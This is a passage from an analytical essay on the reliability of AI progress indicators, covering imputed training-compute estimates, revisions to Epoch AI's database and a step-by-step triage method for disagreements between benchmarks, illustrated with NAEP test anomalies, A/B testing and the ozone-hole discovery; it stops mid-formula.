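| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

Across all the tests, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

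The error for closed models could be larger. Training becomes more efficient over time, so a newer model needs less compute to reach the same score, and the method will overestimate how much it used. Epoch tried to limit this by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, but it says the closed models were probably even more efficient. It did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which raise their scores by using extra compute when they answer.

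### How many months an error is worth

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. An error can therefore be converted into time on that trend:

time in years = ln(error factor) / ln(5)

| Source of uncertainty | Factor | Time on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization of 30% or 50% | 1.7 | 4 months |
| Imputation, average error | 2.2 | 6 months |
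| Epoch's "confident" label | 3 | 8 months |
| Imputation, top of the 90% interval | 5 | 1 year |
| Epoch's "likely" label | 10 | 17 months |
| Epoch's "speculative" label | 31 | 26 months |

The labels give 90% intervals in both directions, so a "speculative" estimate could place a model two years too early or too late. A comparison between two models is subject to the errors in both estimates. If both estimates are imputed and their errors are independent, their ratio is typically off by a factor of about 3, or eight months of compute growth.

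OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shows how much the choice of method can matter. Epoch AI's list of the largest models puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure imputed from benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based on evidence that included satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona.

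Each H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. With 63,000 chips, 122 days and 40% utilization, all near the middle of their ranges, the total is 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the imputed figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵. Using the lowest value of every input gives 9.2 × 10²⁵, still higher than the imputed figure, and using the highest gives 7.1 × 10²⁶.

If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, it would have reached about 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025. GPT-4.5 is 15 months behind that trend by the imputed figure and five months behind by the middle hardware figure. An analyst who used the imputed figure might conclude that OpenAI had almost stopped increasing the compute in its training runs.

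The hardware figure is probably closer to the true value, because Epoch says it has more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its training FLOP. But the calculation assumes that OpenAI used the whole cluster throughout training, and Epoch describes the start and end dates only as likely.

### When compute and capability cannot disagree

Imputation creates a problem for anyone who compares compute with capability. If an analyst estimates a model's compute from its scores and then plots those scores against the estimate, the model will fall close to the usual curve whatever its true compute was.

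We can write the imputed figure as:

imputed compute ≈ true compute × relative efficiency

A model's relative efficiency is the compute that reference models would need to match its scores, divided by the compute it actually used. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a reference model trained with 4.6 times as much compute. If its training compute had been undisclosed, imputation would have recorded the larger figure. DeepSeek-V2 would then have looked like an ordinary model trained with more compute, and the data would have hidden a real divergence, in which capability had moved ahead of compute.

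The same thing may have happened in the other direction with GPT-4.5. If it was trained with 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it scored like a reference model trained with a quarter as much. The imputed figure would then obscure a disappointing return on a very large training run. But a factor of 4 is within the method's 90% interval, so the low estimate could also be ordinary error.

Epoch advises leaving imputed values out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out. Doing so would remove many of the best-known models. Epoch lists 33 models that it believes used at least 10²⁵ FLOP and gives a figure for 25 of them. Seven of those figures, including the ones for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are based on benchmark scores alone, and two more are based partly on benchmark scores. Epoch included the eight models without a figure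 partly because of how well they perform.

Using a model's performance to estimate its compute can change which side of a legal threshold it falls on. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But the company had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2, and Epoch lists Inflection-2.5 at the same amount because it outperforms Inflection-2. Epoch also names 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

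Training cost can provide a more independent check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilization, the imputed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $51 million. That roughly agrees with Amodei's figure, and neither the hourly price nor his statement depends on benchmark scores. But "a few" tens of millions could mean $20 million or $50 million, so the check cannot detect an error much smaller than a factor of 2 or 3.

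### Did GPT-5 use more compute than GPT-4.5?

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 took less compute to train, whereas every earlier GPT model had taken more than its predecessor. If so, capability rose from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 while training compute fell.

A change in the stages of training explains this. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and solve problems, often with reinforcement learning. Until 2024, pretraining usually took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that these methods could cut the pretraining needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth.

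Epoch illustrates the saving with a model that takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

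OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it chose a smaller one because experiments on large models take longer, suitable training data were scarce and competitors were releasing strong models. This account is plausible but inferred from incentives and costs. Epoch gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5, so its conclusion that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute rests on weaker evidence than a comparison of two known training runs.

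Whether compute fell also depends on which compute we count:

| What is counted | GPT-5 compared with GPT-4.5 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very likely less | Follows from Epoch's argument for a smaller model |
| Post-training | Probably more | OpenAI's emphasis on reasoning methods |
| The whole final training run | Very likely less | Epoch's inference from costs and time pressure |
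| The final run plus experiments | Probably more | Reported and projected spending |
| All of these plus the training of models that produced synthetic data | Unknown | OpenAI has not disclosed enough |

OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure combines $3 billion for training with an assumed $2 billion for research. Reports had put research compute at $1 billion, but that was one year's share of a cost that the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which gives $2 billion. If the period was four years, the 2024 total would be $7 billion, and the increase in 2025 would be 29% instead of 80%.

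Those totals cover a company's whole year, not one model. Some of the 2025 money paid for work after GPT-5's release, and some of the 2024 money paid for work that helped GPT-5. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments waste more chip time than final runs, through failed jobs and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on research usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. The evidence therefore hardly supports a stronger conclusion than "probably more".

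The gap between a final run and total research compute is large at other companies too. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Total spending for these two comes from their IPO filings, which are more reliable than the leaked figures for OpenAI. The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, and excluding that model's family lowers the estimate to 12.2%.

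A definition that hardly mattered in 2023 can thus become important later. Suppose a developer keeps pretraining compute at 100 units, while post-training compute starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months, which Epoch cites as one estimate of the rate. After eight months, post-training also takes 100 units. A series that counts only pretraining stays flat, while one that counts both has doubled, a difference equal to about five months of growth at the trend rate. Post-training can't grow this fast for long, because it would soon use up the whole compute budget.

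Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, can make a bigger difference. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B wrote one trillion of those tokens. Generating them takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP in total, which adds 13% to the smaller model's compute. If we also count the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model, the total is about seven times the original figure. Attributing all of that to one small model seems excessive when the larger model has other uses, but no rule for dividing it is obviously correct.

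The trend in training compute depends on which models an analyst follows. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute. At a growth rate of five times a year, compute would have grown 56-fold over that period. The fivefold trend describes the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the most capable. Comparing the best benchmark scores with the largest training runs can therefore mean comparing different models.

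### Changes in Epoch's estimates and rules

Many public charts of training compute use Epoch AI's database. A May 2026 copy of Epoch's *Changelog* has only three entries, all about documentation and presentation, and none records a new estimate for a particular model. Readers have to compare Epoch's publications from different dates to find changes in its estimates.

Most of the estimates in the 2025 copy of the database reappear unchanged in the later list of the largest models, apart from rounding. At least three others differ between sources:

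| Model | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵, imputed | About 2.6 × 10²⁶, from the middle of Epoch's hardware ranges |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵, imputed | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵, in the analysis of OpenAI's spending |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵, while still in training | More than three times GPT-4, or above 6.3 × 10²⁵ |

These differences are between analyses, and Epoch may not have entered all the second figures in its database. The causes of the differences also vary. For GPT-4.5, the kind of evidence differs. For GPT-4o, the second source gives a range with a logarithmic midpoint of 2.2 × 10²⁵. Epoch called the first figure for Behemoth preliminary, so the higher one could reflect further training, a new estimate or loose wording.

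The 2025 copy also shows that an estimate can be missing at first. It lists models in order of compute and goes directly from Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10²⁵. GPT-4.5's imputed figure would place it between them. When Epoch added that figure, a chart of the largest models gained a point for February 2025, although the only change was the added estimate.

Epoch has also changed which models qualify for its main categories:

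| Rule | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that make a model "notable" | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Training cost that makes a model "notable" | Over $1 million | Over $1 million or at least 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is greater |
| "Frontier" model | Top 10 by compute at release | Top 5 by compute at release |

The lower citation bar appears in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) quotes both the lower bar and the simpler cost rule. The newer versions appear in a June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, but a November 2026 copy of Epoch AI's main data page still lists a bar of 1,000 citations, so users cannot tell from the documentation which bar applies.

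Copies of Epoch AI's page show that the frontier rule changed from top 10 to top 5 between 28 July and 8 October 2026.

Either kind of rule can change a chart. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. If that were the record, the new cost threshold would be $5 million, and a $2 million model that once qualified would have to count as notable for another reason. The number of notable models could then fall even if developers released as many models as before. For the frontier rule, if ten models used 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 units of compute, the average would be 4.2 for all ten and 6.6 for the top five. Switching from all ten to the top five would raise the average by 57%, which would look like more than three months of growth.

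The definition of training compute has also changed. The 2024 guide defines it as pretraining plus fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). In the current documentation, the main figure is still called total training compute, but fine-tuning has a separate column. Anyone who combines old and new copies of the data should check which column includes post-training compute.

### Keeping dated copies

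According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, Epoch adds models almost daily, often fills in their compute later and refreshes its downloadable file every day. A user who downloads only the latest file can see the current estimate but not the one it replaced. Users can preserve earlier estimates by saving dated copies of the file, or vintages. Third parties sometimes keep vintages too, and the dataset host DataHub has one dated 19 March 2026.

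Comparing two copies row by row separates most causes of a change:

| Difference between the copies | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| New row with a recent release date | A new model |
| New row with an old release date | A late addition |
| Compute was blank and now has a value | A late estimate |
| Compute changed for the same model | A revision |
| Compute stayed the same but the category changed | A new inclusion rule or, for notable models, new evidence such as more citations |

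Only the first row of this table describes a new event in AI development. To measure how much the others matter, we can split the growth in the largest training run into two parts:

apparent growth = growth within the new copy × revision of the old figure

Suppose the largest model in a March copy of Epoch's data used 6 units of compute. By September, Epoch has revised that model's figure to 24 units, and a new model has used 30. Comparing the March maximum with the September maximum gives fivefold growth in six months, which is a full year's growth at the trend rate. But within the September copy, compute grew from 24 to 30 units, a factor of 1.25, and the remaining factor of 4 comes from the revision.

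Using one copy for both dates removes that error, but the recent entries in that copy may be incomplete. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their model for this reason. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a different assumption about late entries nearly doubled the forecast for 2030. The yearly number of notable models with compute estimates had fallen slightly since 2021. Using the data to 2024 unadjusted gave growth of 18% a year and a forecast of 162 models in 2030. Assuming that late reporting caused the whole fall gave 25% growth and 310 models.

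Early estimates may also differ systematically from later ones. If analysts tend to impute a new model's compute at first and find hardware evidence months later, the newest models in any copy of the database will have the least reliable figures. An analyst with saved copies can compare each model's first estimate with the first estimates of its predecessors, and then compare only models that have been in the database for at least a year. If the newest models fall behind the trend on the latest figures but not on first estimates, revisions to the older models are the more likely cause of the gap.

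## The order of checks: how to triage a disagreement

Triage is a fixed sequence of checks that classifies a divergence as a measurement artifact, a real change or unresolved. Seven checks cover the artifacts that most often affect AI indicators. The quickest take an hour or so with published figures, while the most demanding needs new test runs, so an analyst who starts with the quick ones may not need the rest.

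### The seven checks

| | Question | Data needed | Clears the readings | Implicates an artifact or noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the gap larger than the combined error? | Numbers of questions and runs, error bars, how this pair has varied before | The gap is well outside the error | The gap is within the error |
| 2 | Did a version, scoring rule or vintage change? | Changelogs, saved copies of the data | The gap stays when one version covers all dates | The gap opens on the date of the change and shrinks under one version |
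| 3 | Do both readings cover the same models, dates and definitions? | Lists of what each reading includes | The gap stays in a matched set | The gap shrinks in a matched set |
| 4 | Were the test conditions the same? | Prompts, scaffolds, budgets, error logs | The gap stays under matched conditions | The gap shrinks under matched conditions |
| 5 | Is either measure near its ceiling or the edge of its tasks? | Scores, audits of faulty items, task lengths | Both readings are mid-range, or the gap stays after a correction | The gap shrinks after a correction for the limit |
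| 6 | Does the gap persist on fresh or private items? | Unseen items of the same type and difficulty | It persists | It shrinks |
| 7 | Does it survive a bridge run? | Old and new measures, both run on the same models | The change of measure is too small to explain the gap | The change of measure explains the gap |

### Error, version and coverage

A gap of 8 points with a standard error of 4.2 is 1.9 standard errors from zero, and chance alone produces a gap that large about 6% of the time. But an analyst who follows ten indicators is comparing 45 pairs. If they flag every gap that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, they will get about two false alarms at each review.

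Companies have the same problem on a larger scale when they run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a data check that every test must pass before anyone sees its outcome. The check raises an alarm only if chance would produce the observed fault less than once in 2,000 tests. With 45 pairs of indicators, the same threshold would give a false alarm about once in 44 reviews.

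But that threshold requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, or 15 points in the example above. Microsoft can be this strict because its tests have many users, but on a benchmark with 198 questions, the same rule would miss most real gaps. A reasonable compromise is to start triage at the 5% level and require stronger evidence before calling a gap a real anomaly.

Time horizons need an even wider margin. METR says the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. If two horizons had independent errors of that size, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of 2.7, or about six months of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. The uncertainty is smaller when both models take the same tasks, because the errors partly cancel.

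An analyst can also underestimate how much two indicators normally disagree. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on public leaderboards are variants of a few base models. If 40 entries come from eight base models, they may provide little more information than eight independent entries, and the true standard error could be more than twice the one calculated by treating all 40 as independent.

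The version check starts with dates. For example, METR's correction of March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Changelogs can leave out revisions to single values, such as a new estimate of one model's training compute, so the analyst also needs saved copies of the data.

A small part of a test can shift all of its results. School tests use mostly new questions each year, so testers repeat a few "anchor items" to put both years' scores on one scale, a procedure called equating. The share of Florida third-graders rated proficient in reading once rose and then dropped sharply. Buros, a testing center that investigated, thought the anchor items in the 2006 test were the most likely cause. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a similar weak point because it links benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them.

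For the coverage check, the analyst recalculates both readings for the same models, companies or events. Comparing only the same companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index reduced its fall in 2025 from 17 points to 6. The analyst can also compare the number of results that should exist with the number that do. In online experiments, this comparison is used to detect a sample ratio mismatch, in which the share of users in each group differs from the planned split.

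*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* gives a rule of thumb for large experiments: if the two groups should be the same size, a ratio of their sizes below 0.99 or above 1.01 probably means a serious problem. With a million users, a ratio of 0.99 is five standard errors from an even split. With 10,000 users, it is only half a standard error away, which is why Microsoft uses a statistical test rather than the ratio alone.

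Missing results can reverse a conclusion. A team at MSN, Microsoft's news site, increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16 and expected users to engage with it more. The data showed less engagement, but the experiment failed the ratio check. The team found that some users had engaged so heavily with the new version that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them. With those users restored, the data showed more engagement. Microsoft found that about 6% of its A/B tests failed the ratio check.

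### Conditions, limits and exposure

The conditions check matters most for agent benchmarks, where Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone could shift a model's score by up to 15 points. If the testers have not published their settings, the analyst cannot count this check as clean, because the settings may have differed.

Evaluators can make this check easier by rerunning one or two old models whenever they test a new one. If the old models' scores have changed too, the test conditions are the likely cause. This is similar to an A/A test, in which both groups get the same product, so a difference larger than chance must come from the measuring system. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) lists A/A tests among the checks that companies need before they can trust their testing software.

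Ceilings require a correction before any comparison. If the gap shrinks when scores are converted to log-odds or divided by the effective ceiling (about 84% for SWE-bench Verified), the ceiling explains at least part of it. There is no simple correction for readings near the upper limit of METR's task set. Such a reading may be wrong, but a very large real improvement would also put a model there, so the check can show that the reading is unreliable without showing that the gap is spurious.

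Fresh or private items test for contamination, as long as they match the old items in type and difficulty. METR's private tasks don't fully match, because they leave out a whole group of optimization problems. Exposure can affect human tests too. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a science question about acid rain that became easier for American pupils over the years, probably because acid rain was in the news. A version check would not have caught this, because the question had not changed.

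### Bridge runs

A bridge run directly measures the effect of changing a test, whereas most of the other checks look for signs of an artifact. The need for one became clear in 1987, when staff at the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) compiled the results of the 1986 reading test. Since 1984, scores had fallen steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds but risen slightly among 13-year-olds.

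Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes to the test or estimate the effect of those changes from their data. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reports an outside panel's possible explanations: the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year and asked more background questions. These explanations were plausible, but nobody had measured how many points each change accounted for.

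NAEP's staff therefore planned a bridge run for 1988 (Education Week, 1988). *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that reading had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, then recovered. The much larger fall that NAEP first found probably came from asking the old questions in a new context. The investigators still called the results "not fully understood" and advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

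When NAEP updated its long-term test in 2004, it ran the old and new versions together. NCES's *2004 Bridge Study* explains that students were randomly assigned to a version, which ruled out most other explanations for a difference. The only remaining cause was that the new version included students with disabilities and English learners whom the old one would have excluded. NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress* gives about 14,000 students per subject for the old test and 22,000 to 24,000 for the new one.

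AI evaluators have an easier job because they can run the same model on both versions of a test, and it keeps no memory of the first run. Such a bridge run should include at least one old model and one new one, since a new scaffold can help some models more than others. Bridge runs can be expensive (each of GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $17,000), and they are impossible once a developer has withdrawn the old model.

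Keeping the old test forever would avoid the need for a bridge, but *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) warns that a test can miss real progress if its definition of a subject falls behind the field. After 1986, NAEP dealt with this by running two programs, a main test that could change and a long-term test that stayed nearly the same. AI evaluators could likewise freeze a small set of tasks and keep updating the rest.

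### When to change the order

Cost is a good guide to the order only if the checks are about equally likely to find something. If each check looks for a different cause, and the search stops when one of them explains the gap, the lowest expected cost comes from ranking the checks by:

chance of finding the cause / cost of the check

Suppose a version check takes 1 hour and has a 10% chance of finding the cause, while a conditions check takes 3 hours and has a 45% chance. Starting with the version check takes 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 hours on average. Starting with the conditions check takes 3 + 0.55 × 1 = 3.55 hours, so the longer check should go first.

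In practice, the order often depends on a known event. If an evaluator has just announced a new scaffold, the analyst should check test conditions first. For surveys and incident counts, coverage and definitions come first because there are no test items to examine. If a developer is about to withdraw an old model, the analyst can't put off the bridge run until the easier checks are done.

### The traces that artifacts leave

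| Cause | What moves | Direction | When | Do older models or periods move too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | A public benchmark | Up | With models trained after the leak | No |
| Ceiling or faulty items | The benchmark near its limit | Flattens | As the best models approach the limit | No, weaker models still have room to gain |
| New version, scoring rule or fitted curve | The revised measure | Either | On the date of the new edition | Yes, once someone recalculates them, often by different amounts |
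| Better scaffold or larger budget | The test that adopts it | Usually up | With the first models tested that way | Only if someone reruns them |
| Safeguards that block tasks | The affected test | Down | With the protected model | No |
| Lost disclosure | The highest or average published value | Flat or down, if the largest models drop out | When developers stop publishing | No |
| Broader question or new duty to report | A survey result or count | Up | When the rule changes | No, unless the new rule covers past events |
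| Late reports | A count by date of event | Too low at first, then up | As reports arrive | Yes, past periods rise |
| Revised compute estimate | The compute series | Either | In a new vintage | Yes, but only the revised models |
| Real change in AI, for comparison | Indicators of the affected ability | Either | With new models | No |

The last column is often the most informative. A model with fixed weights can't improve after its release, so if its score rises, something about the measurement has changed. This is less certain for closed models, because developers may update them without changing the name.

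Contamination looks almost the same as real improvement, because both raise the scores of new models but not old ones. Fresh questions can distinguish the two, as can a second indicator of the same ability that shares no questions with the first.

### Comparing the artifact with the gap

An artifact explains a divergence only if it is large enough, so the analyst subtracts its estimated size from the gap:

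remainder = gap − estimated artifact

If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the remainder is √(SE_gap² + SE_artifact²). The analyst should decide in advance how large a remainder would matter. In the following examples the gap is 15 points, and anything above 5 points matters:

| Estimated artifact | Remainder (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 1 (−2 to 4) | Artifact |
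| 5 points | 10 (7 to 13) | Partly artifact |
| 9 points | 6 (−4 to 16) | Unresolved |
| 0 points | 15 (12 to 18) | Real anomaly |

In the "unresolved" case, the best estimate is that the artifact explains more than half of the gap, but the data are also consistent with a remainder of 16 points, which is too large to dismiss. A gap is also unresolved if nobody can estimate the artifact's size, as NAEP's investigators could not before the bridge run.

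Calling a disagreement a "real anomaly" means that the usual relation between two indicators no longer holds, whatever the reason. For example, one ability may have improved faster than another while AI progress as a whole continued at the same pace.

### How much a clean check should change a belief

Suppose that 20% of gaps like the one in question are real. A check finds no artifact in 90% of real cases and 30% of spurious ones. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the gap is real:

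new odds = old odds × (0.9 / 0.3)

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, so one clean check raises the odds to 0.75, or a probability of about 43%. A second, independent clean check raises them to 2.25, or about 69%. If the first check instead finds an artifact, it multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7, and the probability falls to 3.4%.

The starting probability matters a great deal:

| Starting probability | One clean check | Two independent clean checks | One check that finds an artifact |
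|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 12.5% |

Experience with A/B tests gives some reason to doubt surprising results at first. In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, Ron Kohavi recalls questioning extreme results many times at Microsoft and Airbnb, and says that "probably 9 out of 10 times" there was an issue that invalidated the result. This is one person's recollection from another field, and it covers only extreme results. An analyst of AI indicators would get a better starting estimate from a record of past gaps between indicators and whether each proved real.

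The rise from 43% to 69% also depends on the two checks being independent. Checks of the version and the test conditions may both rely on the developer's documentation, and if the developer left out a change, both will look clean. Suppose that half the time the second check repeats the result of the first. After one clean result, the chance of a second is then 95% for a real gap and 65% for a spurious one. The probability that the gap is real rises from 43% to only 52%, and if the second check always repeats the first, it stays at 43%.

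When checks look for different artifacts, each clean result can raise the probability that a gap is real by more than the one before. Suppose that version, coverage, conditions, ceilings and contamination each cause 18% of spurious gaps, and that unknown causes produce the other 10%. Suppose also that each check always finds its own cause and never raises a false alarm. If the probability that the gap is real starts at 20%, one clean check raises it only to 23%, because four known causes remain. Four clean checks raise it to 47%, and the fifth raises it to 71%, which is the limit because the checks can't rule out the unknown causes.

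### The Antarctic ozone hole

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives NASA's account, which is quite different from the popular one. In the popular version, NASA's software discarded satellite readings of very low ozone over Antarctica because they looked like errors, and NASA then missed the ozone hole until British scientists reported it in May 1985.

The Nimbus-7 satellite measured ultraviolet light, and software converted the measurements into ozone amounts. The software used 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, with total ozone between 200 and 650 Dobson units (one unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick). It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them but did not delete them.

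NASA processed the data for October 1983 in June 1984, and according to Bhartia and McPeters, staff noticed the problem within hours. They suspected a fault in the instrument, which was well past its design lifetime of one year, but soon ruled that out. They then compared the satellite's readings with ground measurements, which was a sensible check. The South Pole station had reported values about twice as high, which looked normal.

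The South Pole values were wrong. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, explains that the station's operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. The British station at Halley Bay had correct measurements but hadn't sent them to the world data center that NASA used. New South Pole data confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984. The NASA team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

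Joe Farman, who led the British work, remembered events differently. In an interview that a reader quotes below Gavin's post, he says that NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data and "no-one was looking at it". The abstract is good evidence that the NASA team knew about the low values before the British paper came out. But it doesn't show how quickly they noticed in June, and the only evidence for that is the recollections of people with a stake in the answer.

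On Bhartia and McPeters' dates, 22 months passed between the measurements and NASA's public presentation:

| Period | Months | What NASA was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 to June 1984 | 8 | Data processing |
| June to October 1984 | 4 | Reliable measurements from the ground |
| October to December 1984 | 2 | Completion of the abstract |
| December 1984 to August 1985 | 8 | The conference |

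Checking for an artifact therefore took about four of the 22 months, and most of the delay came from slow processing and publication. If NASA had published the share of flagged readings in June 1984, the British team could have compared it with their own data almost a year before their paper came out.

The case also shows that a check can make a real effect look like a measurement error. The comparison with the South Pole was supposed to be independent evidence, but it was misleading because the reference was faulty. As in the MSN experiment, the unusual values that a filter set aside were the real effect. METR's warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable calls for similar care, because a sudden leap in ability would first appear as a reading in that range.

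### Does triage explain away real warnings?

Triage gives people who dislike a result a respectable way to dismiss it, because they can almost always find some artifact to blame. An AI developer, for example, might blame a worrying score on the scaffold. Edward Haertel, who chaired the panel on NAEP's reading scores, warned that a test does little good if "when something surprising shows up, people look for other explanations". Jeanne Chall of Harvard, a member of his panel, thought this was happening with the NAEP scores. She argued that the fall in reading was real and that changes in teaching had caused it. The 1988 bridge run later showed a decline, though a much smaller one than the original scores had suggested.

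The numbers from the probability example strengthen this objection. If each of seven independent checks wrongly finds an artifact in 10% of real cases, an analyst who stops at the first artifact will dismiss 52% of real anomalies (1 − 0.9⁷). Requiring the artifact to be large enough to explain the gap prevents many of these errors, because false findings are often too small.

Before seeing a result, the evaluator should write down the order of the checks, how large a gap triggers them, and how much of the gap would have to remain after the checks to matter. This makes it harder to keep looking until a convenient explanation turns up. A fixed list won't catch an artifact that nobody anticipated, so the evaluator should allow extra checks but report them separately.

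A deadline keeps evaluators from using triage as an excuse not to report a disagreement. NAEP's contractor delayed the 1986 results by more than five months while it looked for an explanation. Under a four-week deadline, for example, the evaluator would publish the gap after four weeks and label it unresolved if no one had explained it. The investigation could then continue in public, where others may have the missing data, as the British team did in the ozone case.

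Indicators that agree need the same scrutiny as indicators that disagree. If analysts check only the readings that break a trend, they will correct errors that make AI progress look unusual and keep errors that make it look normal. Microsoft avoids this bias by running its ratio check on every experiment. Fully triaging every pair of AI indicators would take too long, but an evaluator could run the quick checks on all of them and the slow ones on a random sample. The evaluator could also use the sample to measure how often the checks raise false alarms and replace the invented 10% with that rate.

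Finally, people can take precautions before they know whether a gap is real. A precaution is worth its cost if:

probability that the gap is real × harm it would prevent > cost of the precaution

If there is a 43% chance that the gap is real, a precaution is justified when its burden is less than 43% of the harm it would prevent. Even at 3.4%, it is justified if that harm is about 30 times the burden. An AI developer facing a possible jump in a dangerous ability could limit access to the model for a few weeks or monitor its use more closely. Both steps are easy to reverse if the gap turns out to be spurious.

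## A disagreement worked through: did AI progress speed up in 2026?

On 5 November 2026, two organizations published seemingly opposite answers to this question. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated that day, shows the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rising in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in its report on Anthropic that benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

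### The other readings

Older figures add to the confusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, reports that the best ECI score grew by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives three doubling times for the 50% time horizon of leading models: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

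The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

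OpenAI's figures on its own research work seem to point the other way. In September, Naam interpreted them in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* as showing that the company's models had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes on research tasks from January to July, with no sign of growth.

### One unit for all the rates

If a time horizon h doubles every D days, then after t days:

log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/D

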